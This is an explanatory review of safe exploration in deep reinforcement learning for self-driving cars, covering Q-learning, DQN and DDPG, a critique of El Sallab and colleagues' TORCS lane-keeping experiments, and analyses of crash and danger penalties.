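# Safe exploration for self-driving cars trained with deep reinforcement learning

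## What is safe exploration, and why does a learning car need it?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go and video games, where a bad move only loses points. A car that learned this way on a road would sometimes have to steer without good reason to think the manoeuvre was safe, and it could run into a ditch or hit a cyclist.

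El Sallab, Abdou and colleagues (2017) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning framework for Autonomous Driving*, a proposal from the car-parts supplier Valeo, that it is hard to collect labelled examples covering everything other drivers might do at a roundabout or in heavy traffic. A system that learns from its own experience might cope better with these situations. They concede that training on a real car is hard because of the risks, so most research runs in video game engines.

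### Lane keeping as a learning problem

A car whose only job is to stay in its lane might read its sensors ten times a second. The readings make up the *state*: the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading angle and its speed. The *action* is what the car does next, such as steering at a certain angle. After each action, a scoring rule written by the designer returns a *reward*, perhaps one point for every tenth of a second near the centre and nothing near the edge. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network provides it. An *episode* is one training run, from a starting position until the car finishes, fails or somebody stops it.

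The car should not simply chase the next reward, since drifting towards the edge costs little now and a great deal two seconds later. So the goal of learning is the largest expected *return*, the sum of all rewards to come with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

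A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards, the discount and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next. Using a single camera frame as the state breaks this assumption, because the frame does not show how fast the car ahead is moving.

Q-learning is one classic way to find a good policy. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it has seen a reward r and a next state s′, and it corrects the estimate:

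Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket holds the surprise: what the step turned out to be worth, minus what the program had expected. The learning rate α sets how much of the surprise to absorb. (El Sallab and colleagues print "arg max" where "max" belongs. That version cannot work as written, since arg max returns an action, such as "steer left", and one cannot add an action to a reward.)

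A made-up example shows why this matters for safety. Suppose the car values "steer left" at 5 in some state and "steer straight" at 2, but steering left takes it off the road, for a reward of −10. The episode ends there, so the update has no next-state term. With α = 0.1, the estimate for steering left falls to 3.5 after the first crash, 2.15 after the second and 0.935 after the third. The car has to leave the road three times from the same state before it prefers to go straight.

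A table with one entry per state doesn't work for camera images, because they almost never repeat. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, called a *deep Q-network* or DQN. The network takes in four frames at a time, so that motion is visible, and outputs an estimated return for each action in a fixed list. The program then only has to pick the action with the highest estimate. To train the network, they stored the latest million frames of play in a replay memory and drew small random batches from it, because consecutive frames are too alike to learn from in order. For each stored step, they compared the network's estimate with r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), computed with an earlier set of weights, and adjusted the current weights to shrink the squared difference. The same design learned seven Atari games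 and beat a human expert at three. During training, they changed every positive reward to +1 and every negative reward to −1, and left rewards of 0 unchanged. In a car, this would make scraping a kerb as bad as hitting a pedestrian.

A steering angle can take any value within a range. Dividing the controls into discrete settings quickly produces too many combinations to list, since just 21 settings each for steering, accelerator and brake make 9,261. An *actor-critic* method avoids the list by training two networks. The actor takes in the state and outputs a steering angle. The critic takes in the state and that angle and estimates the return, learning much as a DQN does. Training uses the critic to calculate whether steering slightly more to the left or right would raise the estimate, and adjusts the actor's weights accordingly. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap,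 Hunt and colleagues, 2015) made this stable with a replay memory and with slow-moving copies of both networks for computing targets. The method is usually called DDPG, though El Sallab and colleagues call it DDAC, for deep deterministic actor-critic. When Lillicrap and colleagues tried it in TORCS, a car racing simulator, some training runs produced a driver that could complete a circuit, and others never learned a sensible policy.

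### How a car explores, and how that goes wrong

A policy that always takes the action with the best current estimate will never learn that another was better, so it has to explore. The standard ways of exploring are crude. A DQN usually uses ε-greedy, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the best estimate. Mnih and colleagues started with ε at 1, so that every action was random, lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames, and kept it there for the remaining nine million. In a car that makes ten decisions a second, an ε of 0.1 means about one random action every second.

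With an actor-critic method, the designer adds noise to the steering. Independent noise at each step would mostly cancel out in anything as heavy as a car, so Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that is correlated in time, so that a push to the left tends to last for a while before it fades. *Learning robust driving policies without online exploration* (2021) describes such noise in TORCS, tuned to give "a gradual wandering behavior on the road". *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018) used the same type of noise in a real car, where its strength had to be balanced against the safety driver's comfort.

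A small steering error can quickly take a car out of its lane. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a lane 3.6 m wide, has 0.9 m to spare on each side. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a heading error of 2 degrees moves it sideways at 20 × sin 2°, or about 0.7 m/s, so it reaches the edge of the lane in about 1.3 seconds. Turning at 10 degrees per second for a fifth of a second is enough to produce that error. A trained policy would steer back, but early in training the network may well make the error larger.

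None of these methods accounts for danger. A random draw is as likely to pick the oncoming lane as the empty verge. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) add that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because following one bad plan consistently over many steps may do more harm than random actions, which tend to undo each other.

### What counts as safe exploration

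*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, lists five ways a machine learning system may cause accidents. Safe exploration is one of those in which the designer has set the right goal but the learning process causes harm. Amodei and colleagues define the task as ensuring that exploratory actions do not have "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". Their example is a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

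*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the wider field of safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to keep performance reasonable or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes".

Both definitions are loose in a way that matters for cars. The first allows harm to be traded against the value of learning, but a cyclist who is harmed gets little of that value. The "and/or" in the second allows a method that crashes a thousand times during training and drives well afterwards. For driving, it is better to define safe exploration more strictly, as trying new actions in order to learn while avoiding unacceptable harm during the learning itself.

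García and Fernández sort the methods into two families. The first changes the objective so that a high average return is not enough. They borrow an example in which two policies have almost equal expected returns, 311 and 310 (plus the same small term), but in the worst case the first returns 44 and the second 310. Ordinary reinforcement learning selects the first policy because its expected return is one point higher, whereas a worst-case objective selects the second.

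Taken literally, though, a worst-case objective can keep a car from driving at all, because a fatal crash is always conceivable on a road. The survey also reports an experiment near a simulated cliff in which the method's pessimism did more harm than good. Milder versions subtract a penalty for risk, or keep some expected quantity, such as the number of collisions, under a set limit (a *constrained* Markov decision process). García and Fernández object that the constrained versions they reviewed do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. One version of the risk penalty uses the probability of ending in an error state, but the program estimates that probability by repeatedly ending in error states.

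The second family changes how the program explores without changing its objective. The program may start from recordings of a human driver, get help from a teacher in unfamiliar situations, or use a measure of risk to help choose which action to try. García and Fernández acknowledge that the families overlap, since a new objective also changes which actions the program tries.

García and Fernández argue for the second family on the grounds that random exploration has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. A learner in a dangerous environment therefore cannot avoid every bad state unless it has some knowledge that did not come from its own trials. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes the goal of a car that learns how not to crash without crashing first. If García and Fernández are right, that is possible only when somebody supplies the missing knowledge, whether as a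 map, a braking rule, a simulator or a person ready to brake. Recordings alone are not enough, because further exploration soon leads to states they don't cover.

Amodei and colleagues observe that practical projects often hard-code ways to avoid disaster. For example, a learning helicopter that gets too close to the ground switches to a fixed routine for gaining height. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. Staying on the asphalt looks like such a case, but traffic as a whole seems to involve too many hazards to list in advance, including the flooding and sinkholes that El Sallab and colleagues mention.

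### During training or afterwards, fixed or moving

A car may drive dangerously during training even if it drives safely by the end. Most experiments evaluate only the end result. Lillicrap and colleagues, for example, switched off the exploration noise whenever they tested a policy. This is a fair way to measure what the policy has learned, but the scores reflect less erratic driving than occurred during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) noted that much recent work produced a policy that was safe after training, and that safety during training "remains an open problem".

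*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced Safety Gym, proposes measuring safety both during and after training. It scores the finished policy on its task and on its safety, and adds the *cost rate*, which is the number of unsafe events during training divided by the number of training steps. A run of a million steps with 5,000 unsafe events has a cost rate of 0.005, even if the finished policy causes none. Ray and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this measure. Another million steps without an unsafe event would halve the rate, even though the total would still be 5,000.

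Crashes in a simulator hurt nobody, so if training never leaves the simulator, only the finished policy matters. But Amodei and colleagues expect that some exploration in the real world will probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures complex situations perfectly. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that collecting data there means deploying partially trained policies. Their method caps the probability of a catastrophic failure at every round of training. It had far fewer such failures than earlier methods but did not eliminate them.

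The type of danger also matters. Safety Gym, a set of simulated obstacle courses for small robots, separates "hazards", circles on the ground that the robot must not enter, from "gremlins", moving objects that it must not touch. Its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), keeps this distinction. On a road, the hazards correspond to the oncoming lane, the verge or a closed work zone, and the gremlins to other road users.

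A fixed region stays where the map puts it, so the car needs to know only its own position and motion to tell whether it can still stop or turn away in time. That is not enough with a pedestrian. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 29 m and 2.9 seconds to stop, and in that time somebody walking at 1.5 m/s covers 4.3 m, more than the width of the lane. Whether the car's path is safe depends on what the pedestrian does next, which no map contains. The pedestrian may see the car and step back, or keep walking without seeing it. Success with gremlins is weak evidence of safety around pedestrians. *HASARD* (2025), a later benchmark, points out that the hazards in these earlier environments either stand still or follow predetermined paths.

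## What did Sallab and colleagues build in 2017, and what did they show?

El Sallab and colleagues published their framework in January 2017, in the proceedings of a symposium on electronic imaging. Most of the seven-page paper surveys deep reinforcement learning and describes the design of a neural network that turns raw sensor readings into driving commands. In the experiment, which takes up about a page, a simulated car learned to stay on a racing track. The team describes the outcome in words and videos, without measurements.

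### Why reinforcement learning, and why a racing game?

Self-driving systems at the time mostly consisted of separate modules. One detected objects, another estimated the car's own movement, and a final layer combined their outputs. El Sallab and colleagues argued that a module may solve a harder problem than driving requires. A network that labels every object in view does far more work than a driver who only needs to notice the kerb and the car in front. They also argued that modules trained on separate targets may not drive well when combined. Reinforcement learning trains the whole system on one reward, so every part serves the same goal.

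They also thought that people learn to drive in a similar way. A driver works out on the road whether the person in the next car is timid or aggressive, which matters most where drivers have to negotiate, such as at a junction without traffic lights.

Engineers can test each module separately, an advantage that the case against modules leaves out. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2018) kept perception and control apart in *Reinforcement Learning and Deep Learning based Lateral Control for Autonomous Driving*, so they could report that their perception network's estimate of the car's distance from the lane centre was off by 7 cm on average in heavy shadow. With a single network trained only on reward, it is harder to tell whether the car left the lane because of a perception error or a steering error.

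To avoid the risks of training a real car, El Sallab and colleagues used TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator), an open-source racing game with a detailed physics engine. They ran it with an add-on written for a racing competition between computer programs. According to the add-on's manual, *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013), the game sends the driving program sensor readings every 20 milliseconds of simulated time and waits 10 milliseconds for a response. If none comes, the car repeats its last action. With the graphics off, a minute of racing takes about three seconds. After a crash, the program sends a restart request.

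TORCS is a reasonable simulator for studying how a car learns to stay on the road, though a poor one for studying traffic. The manual lists readings for the track edges and rival cars, but none for pedestrians, junctions or traffic lights.

### The proposed network

The design has four stages, which are easier to follow with an example, such as a cyclist who rides behind a parked van and is about to come out in front of the car.

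The first stage, *sensor fusion*, combines camera images, lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) and the car's own speed and position into one large input. Training adjusts the network's weights, so nobody has to specify how much to rely on each sensor, and a sensor that helps to predict reward ends up with more influence.

A *convolutional network* then detects useful patterns by sliding small filters across the image. Successive layers combine simple patterns such as edges into larger ones such as a wheel or a lane marking. El Sallab and colleagues add *attention*, which concentrates the processing on the parts of the scene that matter for driving. Because a car's onboard computer has limited memory and processing power, they recommend a network that processes one small patch at a time and learns which patch to process next. The alternative, running the filters over the whole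 image and then giving more weight to some of the results, saves no computation. They do not discuss the obvious risk that the network never processes the gap beside the van, which would leave the later stages with no information about the cyclist.

Once the van hides the cyclist, no single image contains the information that the car needs. The third stage is a *recurrent network*, which carries a memory from one moment to the next. The version that El Sallab and colleagues favour is the LSTM, short for long short-term memory. They summarise its update as

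hₜ = fₜhₜ₋₁ + iₜxₜ

where hₜ is the memory now, hₜ₋₁ is the memory a moment ago and xₜ is the new input. The factor fₜ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and iₜ sets how much of the new input to add. If fₜ stays near 1 while the van blocks the view, the memory of the cyclist survives. El Sallab and colleagues point out that a Kalman filter, the traditional tool for tracking hidden objects, has an update of the same form, but engineers have to tune it by hand, whereas an LSTM learns its factors from data.

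The last stage plans the car's actions, using a DQN if they are discrete or DDAC if they are continuous. Training sends the error from this stage back through all the others, so the filters, attention and memory adjust to improve the same estimate of return.

This is what *end-to-end* training means. No one labels cyclists for the network, so it learns to recognize them only if doing so helps to predict the reward. In practice, cyclists have to appear in training, and hitting or nearly hitting them has to reduce the reward. A simulator can easily supply these collisions and near misses, but safe exploration is supposed to avoid them on a road.

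El Sallab and colleagues rely on results from Atari games as evidence that these parts work. Hausknecht and Stone had found that memory helped in a version of Pong with a flickering screen, and another group had found that attention picked out the submarine's oxygen gauge in one game and the ball in another. These results make the design plausible, but finding a ball on a plain background is much easier than finding a cyclist in a street.

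### Lane keeping in TORCS

The task was lane keeping. El Sallab and colleagues gave the network a TORCS reading called trackPos and the car's forward speed. The outputs were steering, gear, acceleration and brake. They used a DQN in a setup that divided these controls into discrete settings, and DDAC in another that left them continuous.

Sallab and colleagues describe trackPos as the position of the track borders. According to Loiacono and colleagues, it is the car's distance from the centre line, with 0 on the line, +1 at the left edge and −1 at the right, and the distances to the edges come from a separate set of 19 range finders. Under either description, the network could not tell which way the car was pointing if it really received only trackPos and speed. Take a car halfway between the centre line and the left edge. If it is heading for the edge, it must steer right at once, and if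 it is already on its way back, it should soon straighten up, but the two inputs are the same in both cases.

A memory of the last few positions would solve this problem, which is the kind the recurrent stage is meant to handle. El Sallab and colleagues do not report whether they used that stage. It is also unclear what the convolutional and attention stages could have done in this experiment, since two numbers contain no image to filter or scene to search.

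Both methods kept the lane. The DQN steered abruptly, as one would expect from discrete settings. Full lock in TORCS is 21 degrees, so a car with five evenly spaced settings could steer only at 0, 10.5 or 21 degrees to either side. In a bend that needs 5 degrees, it would have to switch between 0 and 10.5. Five is a made-up number, because Sallab and colleagues do not say how many settings they used. DDAC could hold 5 degrees, and its driving was smoother and, in their judgement, better.

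They also found that the DQN learned faster and drove better without its replay memory. This is surprising, because Mnih and colleagues had introduced the memory to help a DQN learn. El Sallab and colleagues offer no explanation. They put "Q-learning" in brackets after the finding, so they may have compared the DQN with an older, simpler method that had no deep network. In that case, the memory was not the only difference between the two.

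A replay memory can do harm in TORCS if it fills with useless experience. Wang, Jia and Weng (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a DDPG driver with a memory of 100,000 steps. Sometimes the car ran off the track and got stuck, but the simulator failed to end the episode, so the car stood still for up to 60,000 steps. One such episode could fill more than half the memory, and they report that this made training unstable. Whether anything similar happened at Valeo is unknown.

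### Handing over from a simple controller

In a third test, El Sallab and colleagues started with a *proportional controller* that could already drive the car. It limited the speed and steered back towards the centre by an amount proportional to how far the car had strayed. A neural network learned to imitate the controller and gradually took over the driving. Here ε was the chance that an action came from the controller, rather than the chance of a random action as in section 1. At ε = 0 the network drove alone. By the end, the network kept the lane and stayed within the speed limit.

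This is the closest the paper comes to safe exploration. The car never has to begin with random steering, and the network's early mistakes have little time to grow before the controller acts again. But the controller steps in regardless of whether the car is in danger. If the program chooses randomly between the controller and the network at every step, then at ε = 0.1 the network has about a 35% chance of making ten decisions in a row (0.9¹⁰), even when the car is about to leave its lane. A supervisor that watched for danger would protect the car much better while doing the same share of the driving.

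The test also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, since the network learned by copying examples rather than by pursuing a reward. It is unclear what the learning added if a one-line rule can keep the lane. El Sallab and colleagues themselves remark that keeping a lane with no other cars around is much easier than changing lanes in heavy traffic. They base their argument for reinforcement learning on heavy traffic, but they tested only lane keeping.

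Li and colleagues measured how much learning improves lane keeping. They drove the same TORCS car on four tracks with a reinforcement learning controller and with two standard controllers that calculate the steering from a mathematical model of the car, trying three settings of each standard controller per track. The learned controller beat the linear quadratic regulator, the better-known of the two, on every track, but its best score was always less than 1% higher. The other standard controller, model predictive control, scored highest of all on one track. Learning may well be worth the effort in situations that are hard to model, but lane keeping at 60 to 75 km/h isn't hard to model.

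### When should an episode end?

The companion paper, *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (El Sallab, Abdou and colleagues, 2016), is more relevant to safety. Using the same simulator, inputs and outputs, they first compared Q-learning with DDAC on a track with both straights and bends. The two did about equally well on the straights. In the bends, DDAC followed a smooth curve, while Q-learning left visible gaps between successive actions, and they judged it unsuitable there. They were less critical in the 2017 paper, where they reported successful lane keeping with both discrete and continuous actions.

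They then tested, mainly with DDAC, how four rules for ending an episode affected the speed of learning. They counted the track as learned once the car completed 10 laps in a single episode.

| Rule | What ended an episode | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the car turning sideways across the track | Fastest |
| Stuck | Speed falling to about 5 km/h, after the first 100 or so steps | Second |
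| Off track | The car leaving the track | Third |
| Both | Leaving the track or getting stuck | Slowest |

They attribute this to long episodes, which let the car see more of the track. A car that may leave the track and drive back onto it can complete a lap in its first episode. With the off-track rule, every departure sends the car back to the start, so it practises the first bend repeatedly and reaches each later bend only after mastering the ones before it. However, they worried that an unrestricted car might settle into a bad habit, such as staying off the track for good, so they still saw a use for the stricter rules.

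The order is probably real, but it is hard to say how much of it reflects learning, because stricter rules also make it harder to complete 10 laps in one episode. Under the off-track rule, a car must finish all 10 without leaving the track, while with no rule it can leave the track at every bend, be penalized each time and still finish.

A second difficulty is that El Sallab and colleagues discuss learning speed in episodes, which differ greatly in length. Suppose that a car without restrictions needs 10 episodes of 5,000 steps each, and a car with both rules needs 100 episodes of 200 steps. The second car needs ten times as many episodes but drives only 20,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for the first. Which car learned faster therefore depends on whether we count episodes or steps. El Sallab and colleagues do not report the number of steps, or how often the car left the track under each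 rule, which would have been the most useful number for safety.

The off-track rule applies only after the car has left the track, so it can't prevent the departure. The program detects that the car is outside, gives it a large negative reward, and starts a new episode. Sallab and colleagues nevertheless write that "we prevent the car from getting out of the track" during learning, and they therefore expect it to stay on the track in testing as well. Leaving the track in TORCS only leads to a restart, but on a mountain road the car would already have gone over the edge.

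Under the rule, a car that leaves the track receives the penalty and also loses every reward it would have earned later in the episode. If it earns one point per step and γ is 0.99, driving on forever is worth 100 points, so leaving the track loses it up to 100 points plus the penalty. This gives the car a strong reason to avoid a *second* departure from the same place, provided that ordinary driving earns more points than it loses. If the car loses points at most steps, ending the episode early can leave it with a higher total. But the car has to leave the track to learn this, and the next section covers how much a learner can learn from such penalties.

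El Sallab and colleagues expected the finished policies to stay on the track better under the stricter rule, but they report no test of this.

### What the two papers leave out

Neither paper contains a collision rate, a count of track departures or a table of driving results. The companion paper has a graph of learning under the four rules, and the 2017 paper has only descriptions and links to videos. The numbers would have been easy to collect, as TORCS keeps a running total of the damage to the car. (Loiacono and colleagues advise switching damage off in very long experiments, because the game removes a badly damaged car from the race. El Sallab and colleagues do not say whether they did so.)

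Neither paper includes a safety constraint. The design does not limit how close the car may come to the edge, and no separate mechanism checks the network's commands before they reach the wheels. The 2017 paper uses the word "safely" in describing the goal of planning, where unwanted situations bring penalties and a safe arrival brings rewards.

Sallab and colleagues report no test of the attention or recurrent stages either. They list deploying the framework in a simulated environment as future work in their conclusion, which suggests that they had not yet run the complete pipeline even in simulation. Their experiment tested the planning stage, using readings taken directly from the simulator.

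It would also be hard to repeat, because neither paper gives the size of the networks, the amount of exploration noise or a formula for the reward. It is even a little unclear which algorithm DDAC is. In the companion paper, the authors call it an *on-policy* method, meaning one that learns only from actions that its current policy has chosen, but they also refer to it as DDPG, which can learn from older, stored experience.

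Both papers also contain errors in their equations. The formula for training the DQN repeats the "arg max" that section 1 corrected in the Q-learning update. Another equation maximises the network's squared error, although the text correctly describes minimising it. These look like writing mistakes, since a program that followed the equations would hardly have learned to keep a lane.

### Other vehicles

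El Sallab and colleagues claim in both papers' abstracts that the car learned to drive with "simple interaction" with other vehicles, but they report no result on this. In TORCS, a driver detects other cars through a separate set of 36 sensors, each of which measures the distance to the nearest car within a 10-degree slice around the vehicle, up to 200 m away. El Sallab and colleagues do not list these sensors among the network's inputs. Without them, the network could not detect any other cars that may have been on the track.

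Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, show what happens to a learner in that position. They trained their car alone on the track for about 200 episodes. The reward was

R = v cos θ − a·v sin θ − b·|p| − c·v·|p|

where v is the car's speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, p the trackPos reading, and a, b and c are weights. The car earns points for speed along the track and loses them for moving sideways and for straying from the centre. (As printed, sliding towards one side would earn points, because sin θ is negative there. The term needs an absolute value.) Nothing in the formula refers to hitting anything.

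Early in training, the car often hit the walls and, as Sallab and colleagues described it, weaved like a drunk driver. Its speed settled after roughly 100 episodes and its position on the track after about 150. It also learned, without explicit instruction, to slow down before corners to avoid skidding.

Then they raced it against nine computer-controlled cars. It usually took the lead within a lap or two, mostly by being faster through the bends. But it had not learned to avoid collisions, and in one S-bend it got stuck behind a slower car that it made no attempt to steer around. Wang and colleagues explain that training had included no competitors, but they still conclude that their driver can go fast and "ensure functional safety". Their own observations don't support the claim about safety, because the car could handle a fixed hazard that it had met thousands of times but had no skill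 with moving ones.

Another group, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2016), handled other vehicles separately from the learned driver. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Safety Based Control for Autonomous Driving*, which appeared in the same month as the companion paper, they trained a DDPG driver in TORCS without opponents for about 13 hours, then added two hand-written controllers. One steers towards the centre of the track. The other treats nearby cars as if they pushed the learning car away, with a force that becomes eight times as strong when the distance falls to a quarter. The final command is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.4 for the network and 0.3 for each controller.

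So a car could at least react to a vehicle that its network had never learned about. But the added controllers gave no protection during the network's training, when exploration was most erratic, and in a weighted sum, a large enough wrong command from the network can still outweigh theirs. Xiong and colleagues illustrate the method with four typical scenes and give no collision rate. *Combining Policy Gradient and Safety-Based Control for Autonomous Driving* (2023) again combines DDPG with a repulsive force of this kind and tests the combination in TORCS.

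### What to cite the work for

The 2017 paper proposes a single network that fuses sensor data, attends to part of the scene, remembers what is hidden and plans by reinforcement learning. Its experiments show only that both discrete and continuous methods learned to keep a lane in TORCS, and that continuous control was smoother. They do not show that such a car is safe, that it can cope with traffic, or that attention and memory improve its driving. The companion paper supports the order of the four termination rules under its own definition of having learned the track.

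Later researchers mostly cite the two papers as early examples. *Exploring applications of deep reinforcement learning for real-world autonomous driving systems* (2019) lists both in its references, and *Tackling Real-World Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the companion paper. The fullest summary is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a survey by Kiran, Sobh and colleagues, who include two of the original authors, El Sallab and Yogamani. The survey prints the Q-learning update correctly, with "max", and repeats the findings about abrupt steering and replay memory. It adds that the car's aim was to follow the lane at the highest average speed, a detail about the reward that the 2017 paper doesn't give.

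In their survey's table of lane-keeping studies, Kiran and colleagues misleadingly list slower learning and more restrictive termination conditions as drawbacks of continuous actions. In the companion experiment, stricter termination rules slowed learning, but the experiment did not compare the learning speed of discrete and continuous control. The companion paper is therefore a better source for the termination result than the survey.

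## Can a penalty for crashing teach a car to be safe?

The simplest way to discourage a learning car from crashing is to subtract a large number from its reward whenever it hits something or leaves the road. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the driving simulator CARLA, lists collision penalties among the most common reward terms. A penalty can reduce constant crashes to occasional ones, but it is much less useful for making rare crashes rarer, and a large penalty can teach the car not to drive at all.

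### How large would the penalty have to be?

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) analyses this question for a car learning to overtake. A run without an accident has a return between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car completes the manoeuvre and how smoothly. A run with an accident has a return of −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the expected return by pr. When pr is tiny, reckless driving has a higher expected return than careful driving, because the reward from a few more completed overtakes outweighs the accident penalty. To keep p at one in a billion, r therefore has to be far larger than 1/p, or one billion.

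A penalty of that size makes the return extremely noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, satisfies

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr²

With p = 10⁻⁹ and r at its lower limit of 10⁹, the first term is a billion and the second is about 4. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is therefore about 31,600, while ordinary returns differ by at most 2. Estimating a policy's average return to within about 1 point would take a billion runs, and estimating it to within 0.1 would take a hundred billion.

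Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues train with a *policy gradient* method, which runs the current policy and then makes the actions in each run more or less likely in proportion to the run's total reward, or return. One accident would change the network about a billion times as much as an ordinary run. A standard remedy is to subtract a typical return, called a baseline, from each run's return before updating the network. They argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the program would have to estimate the baseline from the same noisy returns.

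The learner also needs accidents to learn from, and if one happens per billion runs, the first takes a billion runs on average. At about 25 seconds per run in their merging experiment, that is nearly 800 years of driving. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) similarly argues that, in training data generally, near misses and crashes hold much of the information about safety but are so rare that estimates of how to improve the network vary widely from one sample to the next.

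The size of the penalty r depends on how much the car gains by being reckless. If recklessness adds only 0.001 to the average return, a penalty of a million is enough to cancel the gain when the accident rate is one in a billion. The standard deviation of the return is then about 32, which is still 16 times the range of ordinary returns.

The argument is much weaker early in training. A car that crashes in one run out of five provides plenty of crashes to learn from, and the effect of a penalty of 10 shows up clearly within a hundred runs. So the variance explains why it is hard to make rare crashes extremely rare with a penalty, but not why some of the learned drivers described below still crash in at least a fifth of their runs.

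### Desires and hard limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from a part of the system that isn't learned. They split the policy into a neural network, which chooses what they call *desires*, and a planner with no learned parts, which turns the desires into a path.

The example is the double merge, where two roads join for a stretch and then separate again. Cars arrive from both sides, and many have to cross to the other side before the roads split. The desires consist of a target speed, a position across the road (in steps of half a lane) and a label for each nearby vehicle: give way to it, go ahead of it, or keep a distance from it.

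The planner scores possible paths against these desires. If the label for a van is "give way", for example, the car should reach the point where their paths cross at least 0.5 seconds after the van does. A path that gets there only 0.2 seconds after the van receives a penalty of 0.3, and one that gets there 0.6 seconds after it receives none. The planner adds this penalty to those for missing the target speed and position, then picks the path with the lowest total that also obeys the hard constraints. A path may not leave the roadway or come close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time. The planner cannot break these constraints to make a merge smoother or faster, even when the desires strongly favor pushing into a gap.

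This also matters for exploration, because the network can try out poor desires while it learns and the planner still rejects the paths that break the constraints.

With eight other vehicles there are 6,561 ways to assign the labels, and seven positions bring the number of possible desires to 45,927, not counting the choice of speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore arrange the decisions in an *options graph*, so that the network makes one small choice at a time. It decides whether to change lane, and if so whether to go, to push (by driving on the lane line) or to stay for now. Then it chooses whether to speed up, and finally it labels the vehicles one by one. This also reduces the noise, which grows with the length of a run, because once the car has decided to change lane, the program can evaluate the labels over the next two or three seconds instead of the full 25.

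They first trained the network to imitate human drivers, then improved it in a simulator by training two groups of cars in turn, keeping one group's policy fixed while the other learned. Because the simulator, the planner and some of the data were proprietary, they call the result "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment". They provide videos but no collision rate, so the case for the split depends on their argument.

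The planner's guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. The edge of the roadway is fixed, but the constraint on other vehicles relies on a prediction of where they will go. Each path in the experiment also covered only one second. At 16 m/s, the speed assumed for the merge, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 2.3 seconds and about 18 m to stop. A path can therefore be free of collisions and still leave the car too close to the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it.

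### Warning the car before it crashes

Another reply to the variance argument is to penalize the car for getting into danger instead of relying on crashes. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so this penalty gives the learner a signal to learn from on most runs. A common measure of danger is *time to collision*, the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a 20 m gap is closing at 5 m/s, the time to collision is 4 seconds.

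In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) tested such a penalty at simulated junctions without traffic lights. For crossing vehicles, the penalty starts when the time to collision falls below 7 seconds, rises to 0.3 at 3.5 seconds and reaches its maximum of 1 at 0.7 seconds. For vehicles on the same road, it grows as the distance between them falls below what both would need to stop safely. The researchers trained one car on a reward for progress, driving style and comfort, and another on the same reward plus the penalty, then tested both at junctions not used in training.

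| Share of test runs | Without danger penalty | With danger penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, light traffic | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| Off the road, light traffic | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| Collision, dense traffic | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Off the road, dense traffic | 0.0% | 12.8% |

Collisions fell by more than a third in dense traffic and by almost half in light traffic, but more road departures offset roughly half of that improvement in both conditions. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off. Road departures may also have increased because the car learned to swerve away from other vehicles, since the danger penalty covers vehicles and obstacles but not the edge of the road. The car still failed in more than a quarter of its runs in light traffic, which is far above the accident rates that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind.

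*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that a car learned to drive safely even with the crash penalty set to zero. The car received a reward at every step, produced with the help of vision-language models, which relate images to text. However, the car in that test received no further reward after a collision, so crashing still meant losing future reward, as leaving the track did under El Sallab and colleagues' off-track rule.

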